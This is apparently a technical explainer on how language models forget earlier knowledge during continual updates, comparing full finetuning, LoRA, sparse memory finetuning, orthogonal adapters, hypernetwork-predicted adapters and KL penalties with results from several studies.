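Rolling back is simplest immediately after an update. A ROME edit adds a single matrix to the weight matrix W, so subtracting that matrix undoes the edit, apart from rounding errors. Later updates complicate this because the system computed them from weights that already included the bad update. It is then safest to restore the last good copy of the weights and recompute the later updates from it.

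## What is lost over a series of small updates

Checks after each update can catch a model that has suddenly broken, but they are much worse at catching a loss of a fraction of a percentage point. A system that learns from its users may lose that much with every message.

### A thousand facts, one at a time

Lin and colleagues also tested the model on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, to measure the accumulated loss from learning their 1,000 trivia facts from the TriviaQA question set. The model's F1 score on NaturalQuestions fell by 89% with full finetuning and by 71% with LoRA. It fell by 11% with the researchers' own method, sparse memory finetuning, which changes only a few slots in a large added memory. The sparse method learned the trivia facts at least as well as the other two.

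These percentages are relative to a low starting score. In runs where training barely changed the model, it scored 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions, so an 89% fall leaves roughly 0.015. If each new fact removed the same fraction of the remaining score, that fraction was only about 0.22%.

The paper is inconsistent about its second held-out benchmark, which is HellaSwag in the text but GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the caption to the main results and in the appendix. A separate comparison of training settings uses HellaSwag. The 89%, 71% and 11% figures all come from NaturalQuestions, so the inconsistency does not affect them.

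The result depends heavily on the learning rate. The limit of 0.000005 for full finetuning applies to AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The appendix repeats the experiment with plain gradient descent, which needs much higher rates:

| Learning rate, full finetuning | F1 on the trivia facts | F1 on NaturalQuestions | Loss on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 or lower | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
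| 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12 |

In the first four rows, the model forgets more as it learns more. In the last row it collapses, with a loss of 12. If that loss is an average per token, it corresponds to a perplexity of about 160,000, compared with 4.5 at the start. Under plain gradient descent, LoRA gave a better tradeoff between learning and forgetting. One LoRA setting reached 0.58 on the trivia facts and kept 0.09 on NaturalQuestions, whereas full finetuning kept only 0.05 after learning about as much.

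At their best settings, full finetuning and LoRA learned as much from the varied document rewritings as sparse memory finetuning did, but they still forgot more. The trade-off between learning and forgetting therefore also occurs with varied data, though narrow data made it worse.

A larger dataset does not remove it either. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on 60,000 medical exam questions:

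| Method | Medical questions | TriviaQA | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Full finetuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Sparse memory | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |

The methods rank in the same order as in Lin and colleagues' experiment, but here the model also learned about half as much with the sparse method as with the others. That may explain some of the sparse method's advantage, since a LoRA run stopped at 36.9% would probably have caused less forgetting too. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the same four researchers trained this model on 1,000 TriviaQA examples. With full finetuning, the model learned little and still got worse at GSM8K.

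### How later updates affect earlier facts

O'Neill and colleagues found severe losses after twenty updates. They trained a model on twenty invented facts, one at a time, and merged each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting on the next fact. After the last update, strict accuracy on the first nineteen facts was 1% with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

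A natural explanation is that varied examples store a fact more securely in the first place. To test this, the researchers trained one fact, followed by the same ten later facts, and changed the training data for the first fact and the later ones independently. They did this for 24 different first facts, with three random seeds each. The table gives strict accuracy on the first fact at the end:

| Training of the first fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
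|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Training on varied examples of the later facts instead of repeated statements raised accuracy on the first fact by an average of 37.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Making the same change for the first fact changed its accuracy by −2.4 points, with an interval that includes zero.

If this holds for preferences, a developer can't protect the Celsius request by preparing excellent training data for it. Whether the model retains the request would depend mostly on how the system trains on later messages, which may come from other people. Varied examples are still worth using, because they help the model apply what it learns and protect what it learned earlier.

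The experiment does not show that variety itself protects the earlier facts, because O'Neill and colleagues did not control for the size of the weight changes. Repetition causes larger changes, and larger changes usually cause more forgetting. If size explains the result, a developer could get some of the same protection by lowering the learning rate for repeated statements. Comparing the two kinds of data after equally large weight changes would help settle this.

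Among the fifteen training set-ups that did not collapse, models that could state a new fact but not use it after one update tended to retain less after twenty (rank correlation −0.68). A developer could treat this gap between stating and using a fact as an early warning, though the correlation may partly reflect the difference between repeated and varied data.

Varied examples did not protect the model's general abilities. After twenty updates, its score on a 100-question test of mathematics, general knowledge and following a requested format had fallen from 81.0% to 62.3%. Its accuracy on questions that required using new invented facts in its prompt had also fallen, from 83.3% to 73.9%. A model damaged in this way may therefore make poorer use of preferences that the system has saved as notes.

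The score on the general test falls by less than one point per update on average. With 100 questions, the standard error is about 4 points, so a system that compares each version only with the previous one could approve all twenty updates. The system should also compare each version with the original model, and stop updating when the total drop in score passes a limit set in advance.

### Erased facts and facts out of reach

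A model that answers questions about a fact incorrectly may still retain some of what it learned. O'Neill and colleagues examined 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact. They measured the log-probability of a sentence stating that fact before the model learned it, just afterwards, and after all twenty updates. In the median case, 69% of the initial increase in log-probability remained after the last update.

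The wrong answers also suggest that later updates interfere with earlier facts, since 225 of the 327 incorrect responses in these cases contained material from a fact the model had learned later. For example, a model asked how to melt Zorvathine might reply with a detail from an unrelated fact it learned several updates later.

The 69% figure is on a logarithmic scale, so the loss in probability is much larger than it suggests. Suppose training raises a sentence's log-probability from −40 to −5, and later updates lower it to about −16. The model has kept 69% of the increase, but the sentence is now about 50,000 times less probable than it was just after training. O'Neill and colleagues note that their evidence is indirect and that they did not show the forgotten facts could be recovered.

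In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) recovered a model's lost answers in a controlled experiment. They trained a small model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of that last stage, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to around 10%.

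To see what remained, the researchers retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the original material and tested them on the other half. The retraining data did not include the test answers, so a model that had lost those facts would have failed. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies saved during the first 150 steps and to 96% for the last copy. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly lost its ability to apply what it knew to that task.

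Narrow finetuning can also weaken trained behaviors, such as refusing harmful requests. Zheng and colleagues found that brief training on refusals largely restored this behavior, which again suggests that the model had not lost everything it had learned.

Models can sometimes recover lost answers without retraining. In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of language tasks and collected questions that the models had once answered correctly but later got wrong. One model, asked whether a sentence followed from another, replied "Health and Wellness", a label from a later task that involved sorting questions by topic. The researchers used a program to search for a meaningless string of text to add to each prompt. With the right string, the models recovered more than 90% of the sampled answers.

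This is weaker evidence than retraining on different material. The program searched separately for each question, targeting either the correct answer or the first fifth of a correct explanation. When a task has only two or three possible labels, this kind of search might produce the correct label even from a model that had lost the skill. The results are more convincing where the search targeted only the start of an explanation, because the model still had to write the rest.

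Longer training can destroy knowledge as well as hide it. In *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) finetuned Llama 2 models for ten passes through a set of instructions and answers. They saved copies during this training, then trained the copies on ordinary web text to restore the models' original style. Early copies then roughly matched or exceeded the original models' scores on two knowledge tests. Late copies improved but still scored clearly below the originals.

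### Why a forgotten fact can come back

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how the same training run can both hide and erase knowledge. They trained a small model on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose hometowns, employers and other details came from separate lists. They then trained it on new people whose details all came from B's lists. Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and later declined slowly. The new training never mentioned group A, so the facts that returned must have survived the collapse.

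The explanation again depends on how much the training examples' gradients agree. In a simplified model, each question produces a hidden state h, and training changes the hidden state of an old fact at a rate of approximately

dh/dt ≈ −α · δ̄

Here δ̄ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state, averaged over the new facts. The constant α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the questions have in common. If all the new answers come from one list, their gradients point in similar directions and δ̄ is large. Every old fact then shifts in nearly the same direction, toward the answers on that list. If the new answers come from both lists, the gradients largely cancel.

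Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and scores Canberra 8, Sydney 6 and Toyota 1. It then learns the employers of many invented people, which adds 9 to the score of every company name. Toyota now scores highest, at 10, but Canberra still scores higher than Sydney, so removing the common shift would restore the correct answer. But training also makes smaller changes that differ from fact to fact. If these lower Canberra's score by 3, Sydney scores highest even without the common shift, and the model has lost the fact in a way that no general correction can repair.

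Recovery without any old data depends on normalization, a step that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. A large common shift takes up most of that length and leaves little for the details that distinguish one fact from another. The shift does not interfere while the model is learning which list the answers come from, but it does once the model has to tell the new people apart, so training reduces it. The fact-specific changes keep accumulating and cause the slow decline at the end.

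Palit and colleagues tested these ideas on OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on real text, by tracking its recall of facts it already knew. When they taught it randomly chosen details about invented people, recall of the old facts fell and then recovered. When they taught it the makers of real products, recall fell and never recovered. They attribute the lasting loss to the fact that the type of product helps predict the type of company, so the common shift continues to help the model and training does not undo it.

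The researchers also split the change to each weight matrix into components and subtracted the largest one. This restored most of the lost facts in both cases, while subtracting a random component of the same size had no effect. Subtracting the largest component also removed some of the new learning, but the model still recalled more old facts than it did after ordinary training to the same accuracy on the new ones. OLMo 2 1B was the only language model of this kind they tested, and the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

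*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) looks for a similar shared component in model edits, including those made with ROME. It trains one mask that switches off some of the edited weights, then tests the mask on edits to other facts. According to O'Neill and colleagues' summary, masking under 10% of the edited weights reversed more than 70% of those edits. An edit may therefore suppress the original fact without deleting it.

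On Palit and colleagues' account, the Celsius request is probably closer to the products than to the invented people, because almost every training example calls for "°C" and a shift toward that answer helps throughout training. Even where recovery is possible, a short update could end before it begins. Training for longer in the hope of recovery would be risky, because the fact-specific damage keeps growing.

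Hidden and erased facts are equally useless to a user, but a developer may be able to restore hidden knowledge with a small amount of training, whereas erased knowledge has to be taught again. The difference also matters when a user withdraws a preference, because training the model on the opposite preference may hide the original without deleting it.

### Whether the model runs out of room

A long series of updates might also fail because the weights have no room left for further changes. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *In-Cell Learning* for a method that limits how far each weight can move. Developers often save memory by rounding each weight to one of 16 values, which can be stored in 4 bits. Many slightly different weights round to the same value, and the method keeps each weight within the range that rounds to its released value. Rounding the updated weights therefore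 recovers the released model.

Each update uses some of the distance between a weight and the nearer end of its range. The researchers gave a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model four updates, each containing 500 new facts. After the first, every further update left about 0.825 of the average room that the previous one had left. If the amount learned is proportional to the room available, and the first update teaches a₁ facts, then update k teaches

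aₖ = a₁ · 0.825ᵏ⁻¹

The measured results were close to this prediction:

| Update | New facts learned, predicted | New facts learned, measured | First 500 facts still recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| 2 | 42.0% | 42.7% | 33.5% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 35.8% | 19.9% |
| 4 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 15.7% |

An endless series of such updates adds up to a₁ / (1 − 0.825), or about 5.7 times what the first update taught. The first update taught about 255 facts, so the limit is roughly 1,450 facts, which the paper reports as 292% of a full set of 500. The model reaches 90% of this limit within twelve updates, because 0.825¹² is about 0.10.

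The limit applies to every fact the model learns, including those it later forgets. Over the four updates, the model learned about 796 facts but could recall only about 385 at the end. Rounding the weights again to new values restores room for new facts but produces a different released model. Doing this after the second update changed 19% of the stored 4-bit values.

Liu, Lu and colleagues caution that the factor of 0.825 may not transfer to other systems. It ranged from 0.78 to 0.85 in comparable runs on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 0.64 to 0.72 on an 8-billion-parameter model, where it fell as the updates continued. Each of their updates held 500 facts, and they did not measure how much room one user's message would take.

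Even in their own method, most of the decline in learning had a cause other than lack of room. When the researchers kept the available range from shrinking, the share of new facts learned still fell from 54.6% to 27.1% over six updates, compared with 54.8% to 18.2% in the ordinary version. They attribute this remaining decline to the function that keeps each weight within its range, which responds less and less to training as weights approach the ends of that range.

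Models also have a more general limit on how much they can store. *Forgetting in Language Models* cites estimates of 2 to 4 bits per weight and shows what happens near that limit. It compares two small models, one trained on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000, that then learned more Spanish under a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, while the heavily trained one could improve only by getting somewhat worse at English.

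This limit is unlikely to explain the losses in Lin and colleagues' experiment. At 2 bits per weight, their 1.3-billion-parameter model could hold about 2.6 billion bits. Liu, Lu and colleagues estimate that one of their real facts contains about 28 bits of information. If a trivia fact is similar, 1,000 of them need about 28,000 bits, or roughly 0.001% of the total. Even a full model would have to overwrite only a tiny part of what it stores to fit them. The 89% loss on NaturalQuestions therefore means the updates disturbed far more of the model than the new facts required.

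## Limiting which weights an update may change

One way to limit the damage from an update is to keep most weights fixed and train only those that the model uses for the message but rarely for other text. Sparse memory finetuning does this, and in Lin and colleagues' experiments the model forgot far less of its earlier knowledge than with full finetuning. LoRA also trains few weights, but it does not take into account what else they affect, and the model forgot much more with LoRA than with sparse memory finetuning.

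### A table of a million slots

Sparse memory finetuning needs a model with a memory layer. In an ordinary feed-forward layer, every weight takes part in processing every token. Lin and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layer in the middle of their model with a table of about a million slots, each holding a key and a value (two lists of trainable numbers). The layer processes a token in four steps:

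1. It computes a query, q, from the token's internal representation.
2. It finds the 32 slots whose keys have the largest dot products with q. Researchers call this top-k retrieval, here with k = 32.
3. It converts the 32 dot products into shares, s₁ to s₃₂, which are positive and add up to 1.
4. It adds up the selected values in those proportions, Σ sᵢvᵢ, and rescales the result to suit the input.

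Four such lookups run in parallel, so a token reads at most 128 slots. Comparing each query with a million keys would be slow, so the model builds every key from two halves. In the smaller memory that Gupta and colleagues used for their medical exam experiment, 128 first halves and 128 second halves combine into 16,384 keys. A lookup therefore starts with 256 comparisons instead of 16,384.

Memory slots that the model doesn't read while processing a batch receive no gradient. But even a batch of 64 rewordings of one sentence can make the model read many thousands of slots, including some that it needs for grammar in every sentence it writes.

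### Choosing which slots to train

To find the slots specific to a message, Lin and colleagues borrowed a formula from document search called TF-IDF. A search engine uses it to pick out words that are common in one document and rare in others, so "the" gets a low score however often it appears. The score of slot i is

score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] · log[(|B| + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

Here c(i) is the number of times the training batch reads slot i, |B| is the number of background batches, and n(i) is the number of those batches that read the slot at least once. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 background batches from DCLM, a large collection of web text. The system needs to compute n(i) only once for each slot and can store the values with the model.

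Suppose a batch about Celsius makes 1,000 reads, all from three slots:

| What the slot helps with | Reads in this batch | Background batches that read it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 600 | 990 | 0.6 × 0.010 = 0.006 |
| Temperatures | 300 | 20 | 0.3 × 3.86 = 1.16 |
| The degree sign | 100 | 4 | 0.1 × 5.30 = 0.53 |

If the system trains only one slot, it trains the one for temperatures. Choosing by the number of reads would instead select the slot for sentence structure, which almost all text uses. Real slots don't have such clearly defined subjects, but the calculation is the same.

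In the experiment on single facts, each step trained only the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots, which hold 512,000 numbers, about 0.05% of the table. The other slots still contributed to the model's output, but they stayed fixed, as did the keys and the rest of the model. A step therefore doesn't change the model's output for a French sentence if the model reads none of those 500 slots when processing it.

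The same property limits what the model can learn. The update can help with a question only if the model reads at least one trained slot when processing it. For the question about the cat in *Rising Damp*, the model read 169 slots that it also read for all the training sentences, and training 25 slots was enough to get the answer right. For a question about an oven, the model might read none of the slots that the system selected from sentences about the weather. Varied training examples should help, because they give the system a chance to find slots that the model reads for both kinds of question.

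### How much the selection matters

Lin and colleagues compared several ways of training the same memory model:

- Training every slot that a batch read taught the facts about as well as training the top 500, but caused more forgetting.
- Choosing slots by raw counts also matched TF-IDF on the new facts if the system trained enough slots, but again the model forgot more. With only 50 slots per step, raw counts did worse on both the new facts and the held-out tests.
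- Full finetuning of the memory model raised its loss on GSM8K to 3.87, compared with less than 1.5 for sparse memory finetuning.

Most of the protection must have come from restricting the update, because full finetuning badly damaged the memory model too. The memory model scored higher than the ordinary model before any updates, which could have accounted for some of its advantage in the main comparison.

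Limiting which weights change still leaves a tradeoff between learning and forgetting. Lin and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of trained slots, from 25 to 1,000, and ran similar searches for LoRA and full finetuning. With most methods, settings that taught more facts also lowered the HellaSwag score, until stronger settings began to damage learning as well. Sparse memory finetuning gave better combinations of fact learning and HellaSwag score than LoRA or full finetuning.

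When sparse memory finetuning, full finetuning and LoRA all used the AdamW optimizer, the sparse method learned about as much as the other two and forgot less. Switching it to stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reduced its forgetting further. With SGD, the best F1 scores on the trivia facts were 0.65 for full finetuning, 0.58 for LoRA and above 0.7 for the sparse method. In the main comparison, each method therefore used the optimizer that suited it best.

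Lin and colleagues write that AdamW's per-weight step sizes, momentum and weight decay can interact with sparse updates in unexpected ways. Momentum, the running average of past gradients, can keep changing a slot after the system stops selecting it. Weight decay normally shrinks all trainable weights slightly at each step, even those the current batch doesn't use.

### Adding a memory to an existing model

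Lin and colleagues' model had its memory layer from the start of pretraining, but most deployed models have none. Goyal and colleagues replaced three feed-forward layers of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model with untrained memory layers. This damaged the model, so they trained the new layers on general assistant conversations before teaching the model anything new.

They also proposed another score based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Let p(i) be slot i's share of the reads in the training batch and b(i) its share in background text. The slot's contribution to the divergence is

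score(i) = p(i) · log[p(i) / b(i)]

If b(i) comes from the background column of the table above, the KL scores of the three slots are −0.29, 0.82 and 0.32, which gives the same order as TF-IDF. In larger cases, the two formulas can rank slots differently. Doubling a slot's share of the reads doubles its TF-IDF score but more than doubles a positive KL score, so KL gives relatively more weight to slots that the batch reads heavily.

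Neither formula was consistently better. TF-IDF preserved more of the model's NaturalQuestions score when Goyal and colleagues trained it on trivia questions. KL made training more stable when they used questions based on Wikipedia documents.

Gupta and colleagues, the same four researchers, then tested whether the model could keep its feed-forward layers and add the memory's output to theirs. They multiplied the memory's output by a scale that started at 0.01, and either fixed this scale or trained it along with the selected slots. These are the results on medical exam questions, with TriviaQA and perplexity as tests of forgetting:

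| Memory | Slot score | Medical questions | TriviaQA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Replaces layers | KL | 35.4% | 17.9% | 16.6 |
| Replaces layers | TF-IDF | 35.5% | 20.7% | 16.5 |
| Added, fixed scale | KL | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| Added, fixed scale | TF-IDF | 34.6% | 25.5% | 12.8 |
| Added, trained scale | KL | 37.8% | 22.3% | 13.1 |
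| Added, trained scale | TF-IDF | 36.9% | 24.5% | 13.5 |

Replacing layers raised the model's medical score by only about one percentage point and lowered its TriviaQA score by five to eight points. Adding a memory with a fixed scale and TF-IDF avoided forgetting, but the model learned almost nothing. LoRA reached 39.0%, higher than every sparse version.

The best sparse result came from an added memory with KL and a fixed scale, which gained a modest but useful 2.5 points with little forgetting. Its perplexity is lower than the original model's, but the version that learned almost no medicine also has lower perplexity than the original. The lower perplexity therefore probably came from the earlier training on conversations. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of that training from the effect of updating few slots.

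### The cost of a memory layer

An added memory makes the model larger. Gupta and colleagues' version has about 52 million weights, which makes the model 10.5% larger. Lin and colleagues replace a layer of 50 million weights with a memory whose values alone come to about a billion numbers. The model reads very few of these for each token, so the memory mainly increases storage requirements.

The method also protects only what the background text contains. DCLM is mostly English, so slots that the model uses for French may appear in few background batches. If the model also reads those slots on a Celsius batch, TF-IDF treats them as safe to change. When Lin and colleagues used the trivia questions themselves as the background, the model learned slightly less and forgot much more. Using NaturalQuestions gave about the same results as DCLM.

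A later update can also overwrite an earlier one. The background counts don't change as the model learns, so a slot that now stores one user's preference still looks unused. If one user has asked for Celsius and a later user asks for kelvin, the system could select the same slot for both. A developer could add each update to the background counts, but later requests about temperature would then go into less suitable slots.

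The table could also fill up. If every update took 500 slots that no other update used, a million slots would hold only 2,000 updates. This figure is calculated rather than measured. The actual limit could be higher, because related updates can share slots and some facts need far fewer than 500, or lower, because the original model already uses part of the table.

### Why low rank is only partial protection

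LoRA doesn't need a memory layer or background text. In 2024, Biderman and colleagues reported that it learns less and forgets less than full finetuning, which is why Lin and colleagues chose it as a comparison. Later experiments mostly support this finding, but they don't show that LoRA is safe.

*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared LoRA with full finetuning by training BERT, an older model that classifies text, on a series of language tasks. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 percentage points with full finetuning and only 0.6 points with LoRA. Even so, average accuracy at the end was lower with LoRA (59.5%) than with full finetuning (64.5%), because LoRA had learned less from the training.

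An adapter limits how many directions a change can have, but it doesn't ensure that those directions are harmless. The smallest adapter has rank 1 and changes a layer's output for an input x by b(a·x), where a and b are lists of trained numbers. Suppose x contains two numbers, the first for features found in all text and the second for temperatures. A Celsius prompt is then (1, 1), and a French prompt without temperatures is (1, 0).

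If a is (0, 1), the adapter changes the output for the Celsius prompt by b and leaves the output for the French prompt unchanged. If a is (1, 1), the adapter still has rank 1, but it changes the Celsius output by 2b and the French output by b. Training on the Celsius prompt moves a in the direction of that prompt's input, (1, 1), because the batch contains no French prompt to counteract the change. ROME's worst edits, each of which also had rank 1, show how much damage a rank-1 change can do.

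Low rank may provide especially little protection when the update concerns a single fact. The gradient from one token in one layer has rank 1, since it is the product of one column of numbers and one row. A batch sums many such gradients, but when it consists of 64 rewordings of one sentence, most of the gradients probably point in a few similar directions. An adapter of rank 32 could then reproduce most of a full finetuning step. Lin and colleagues did not measure this, but it would help explain why LoRA lost 71% of the NaturalQuestions score.

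*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also calls these losses a critical issue. Its method, LaLoRA, estimates how precisely the earlier training determined each adapter weight, and penalizes changes more strongly for weights that were determined more precisely. The penalty provides some of the information about harmful directions that low rank alone doesn't.

### Keeping adapters at right angles

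Another proposal is to keep each new adapter's input directions at right angles to those of earlier adapters, so that successive updates interfere less. O'Neill and colleagues tested a version of this called O-LoRA in their experiment with twenty invented facts. Each fact had its own rank-16 adapter, and the earlier adapters stayed active but fixed. If Aᵢ is the input matrix of an earlier adapter and Aₖ that of the new one, the training loss included the penalty

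λ · Σ ‖AᵢAₖᵀ‖²

The sum covers all earlier adapters and every weight matrix the adapters modify. It is zero when all the input directions are at right angles.

The penalty reduced the average overlap between adapters as intended, from 0.0076 to 0.0029 on a scale where 1 means identical, but it had little effect on forgetting. Final accuracy on questions that required using the first nineteen facts was 44.4% without the penalty, 46.7% with it, and 45.6% when each adapter was merged into the weights in the usual way. With only three runs of each version, these differences are too small to show a benefit. In the same researchers' other experiment, training on varied examples of later facts made a difference of 37.6 points.

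There was hardly any overlap to remove. The adapted layers of Qwen3-4B take inputs of 2,560 numbers, and two random sets of 16 directions in a space that size have an average overlap of 16/2,560, or about 0.006. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, also found little overlap between adapters finetuned on separate passages of text, with an average cosine between 0.001 and 0.025.

Adapters at right angles can still interfere because a single prompt can activate both. For example, if one adapter responds to the direction (1, 0) and another to (0, 1), the input (1, 1) activates both. The right-angle penalty also doesn't account for the original model's knowledge, whereas AlphaEdit is designed to avoid the directions used by existing facts.

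Chaudhry instead separates updates by prompt, using a small network to select a few adapters from a bank for each one. During later training, a penalty preserves the network's selections for earlier tasks. Chaudhry reports no forgetting on those tasks after training Mistral-7B on instruction following and then on code, and describes this as a guarantee. But the penalty doesn't protect the adapters' weights, so later training can still change an adapter that an earlier task uses unless the developer also freezes it. The model must also process each prompt twice, once to select the adapters and once to answer.

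### Predicting an adapter from the text

A system can also avoid taking gradient steps on the message by using a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network. After training on many texts, the hypernetwork can take a new one as input and output a LoRA adapter in a single pass.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, built a hypernetwork for Gemma 2 2B. The frozen language model reads a document, and the hypernetwork converts the resulting internal representations into the A and B matrices of a rank-8 adapter. The hypernetwork's training data included about 900 million tokens of educational web text, with ten generated questions for each document. The language model answered each question with the document in its prompt. The hypernetwork then learned to produce adapters that made the model give the same token probabilities without the document.

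On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. Producing an adapter took less than a second. Training one in the usual way took about 40 seconds even when the researchers used the test question itself, and more than 100 seconds when a model first had to generate questions. On three sets of questions about documents much longer than those in the training data, the adapted model kept about 86%, 54% and 48% of its score with the document in the prompt.

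The predicted adapters also interfered with unrelated questions. Charakorn and colleagues gave the hypernetwork the sentence "You are a useful assistant." and then asked the model SQuAD questions without the passages. The model scored 0.096, compared with 0.201 when the sentence was in the prompt and 0.211 when they trained an adapter on it by gradient descent. They suspect this happened because every question in the hypernetwork's training data was about the text it had been given. Adding unrelated questions might correct this. Without them, an adapter predicted from the Celsius request could easily make the model worse at explaining mortgages.

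Predicted adapters can also be much larger than finetuned ones. Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds on the same passages:

| Language model | Source of adapters | Average norm | Average cosine between adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Doc-to-LoRA | 30.2 | 0.144 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Finetuning | 3.5 to 5.6 | 0.005 to 0.014 |
| Qwen3-8B | SHINE | 209.4 | 0.888 |
| Qwen3-8B | Finetuning | 6.1 to 8.5 | 0.001 to 0.025 |

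*SHINE* (2026) describes a hypernetwork that generates an adapter for a model from a passage of text. It learns first to make the model reproduce texts and then to make it answer questions about them. The adapters for different passages are nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.888, so most of the change to the model has little to do with the particular text.

Storing one adapter per document takes more space as documents accumulate, and joining the adapters produces one of higher rank. Yang and colleagues instead combine the hypernetwork's internal representations of several documents and produce one adapter of the usual rank from the result. This worked better than merging finished adapters, but they tested it on at most ten passages at a time, far fewer than the messages a deployed system would receive.

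A hypernetwork that has learned to store documents can't necessarily handle feedback. In *vSFT*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with Charakorn and colleagues' trained hypernetwork and used it to turn comments on a model's failed attempts at household tasks into adapters. The success rate was close to zero until they retrained the hypernetwork on successful attempts paired with the instructions and feedback that led to them. With up to ten attempts per task, the retrained system reached an average success rate of 92.7%, compared with 78.8% when the model had the feedback in its prompt.

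The retrained hypernetwork also made the model better at following required data formats, which it had not practiced. This is encouraging for preferences, because a format is a rule about how to answer. But the system still stores the feedback as text and makes a new adapter from it after each failure. Household tasks also have a clear test of success, which a preference usually lacks.

Two other studies predict adapters for individual people. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) starts from a written profile of the user. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, start from examples of the user's writing and train the hypernetwork on other people's writing. They tested it with Gemma models of one and two billion parameters, small enough for a phone. For more than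 three quarters of users in almost every configuration, output on product reviews and Reddit posts was closer to the user's own text with the predicted adapter than with a single adapter shared by everyone. Titles of academic papers were harder to personalize with any method. They measured success by word overlap, which is only a rough guide to whether a user would prefer the result.

Augenstein and colleagues warn that their method would work poorly for users unlike anyone in the training data, and expect that only finetuning would help these users much. For example, many people ask for temperatures in Celsius, so a hypernetwork could learn that preference from other people's messages, but a user who wants Réaumur might get Celsius instead.

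## Keeping the updated model close to the old one

Freezing most of the weights only indirectly limits how much a model's answers change, because a small change to the weights can still change many answers. A developer can instead limit the change in answers directly by comparing the probabilities that the old and updated models give to the same text. The usual measure of the difference is KL divergence.

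### Forward and reverse KL divergence

For two probability distributions P and Q over the same tokens,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · log [P(v) / Q(v)]

where the sum covers every token v. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order matters because P supplies the weights in the sum. When one distribution is fixed and the other belongs to the model in training, the divergence is forward if the fixed one comes first and reverse if the model in training comes first.

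The old model is the fixed distribution. Suppose it answers a weather question with "°C" 20% of the time and "°F" 80% of the time.

| "°C" in the updated model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 99% | 3.19 | 1.54 |
| 99.99% | 6.87 | 1.61 |

Between the last two rows, the updated model's probability of "°F" falls from 1% to 0.01%. Forward KL more than doubles because it weights each token by the old model's probability, which is 80% for "°F". Reverse KL barely changes because it weights each token by the updated model's probability, which is close to zero for "°F". The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over answers written by the old model for forward KL and by the updated model for reverse KL.

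### Adding a penalty to the loss

A KL penalty adds the divergence from the old model to the loss on the new material:

L = L_new + λ · KL(p_old‖p)

The developer averages the second term over a set of prompts and chooses λ, which sets its weight. Reinforcement learning often uses the reverse version, maximizing the reward r minus β · KL(p‖p_old). Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, give the distribution that this objective favors:

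p\*(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

If "°C" earns a reward of 1 and "°F" earns 0, the best odds of "°C" are the old odds multiplied by e^(1/β). A starting probability of 20% rises to 40% with β = 1, to 93% with β = 0.25, and to almost exactly 100% with β = 0.05, the value Chen and colleagues used. A penalty that small would not prevent the model from learning the request.

A penalty on divergence from the old model does nothing on the first gradient step if the update starts from that model. The two models are then identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The penalty can only pull the weights back on later steps, so it has no effect on an update that consists of one large step, unless the developer measures the divergence from an earlier version of the model.

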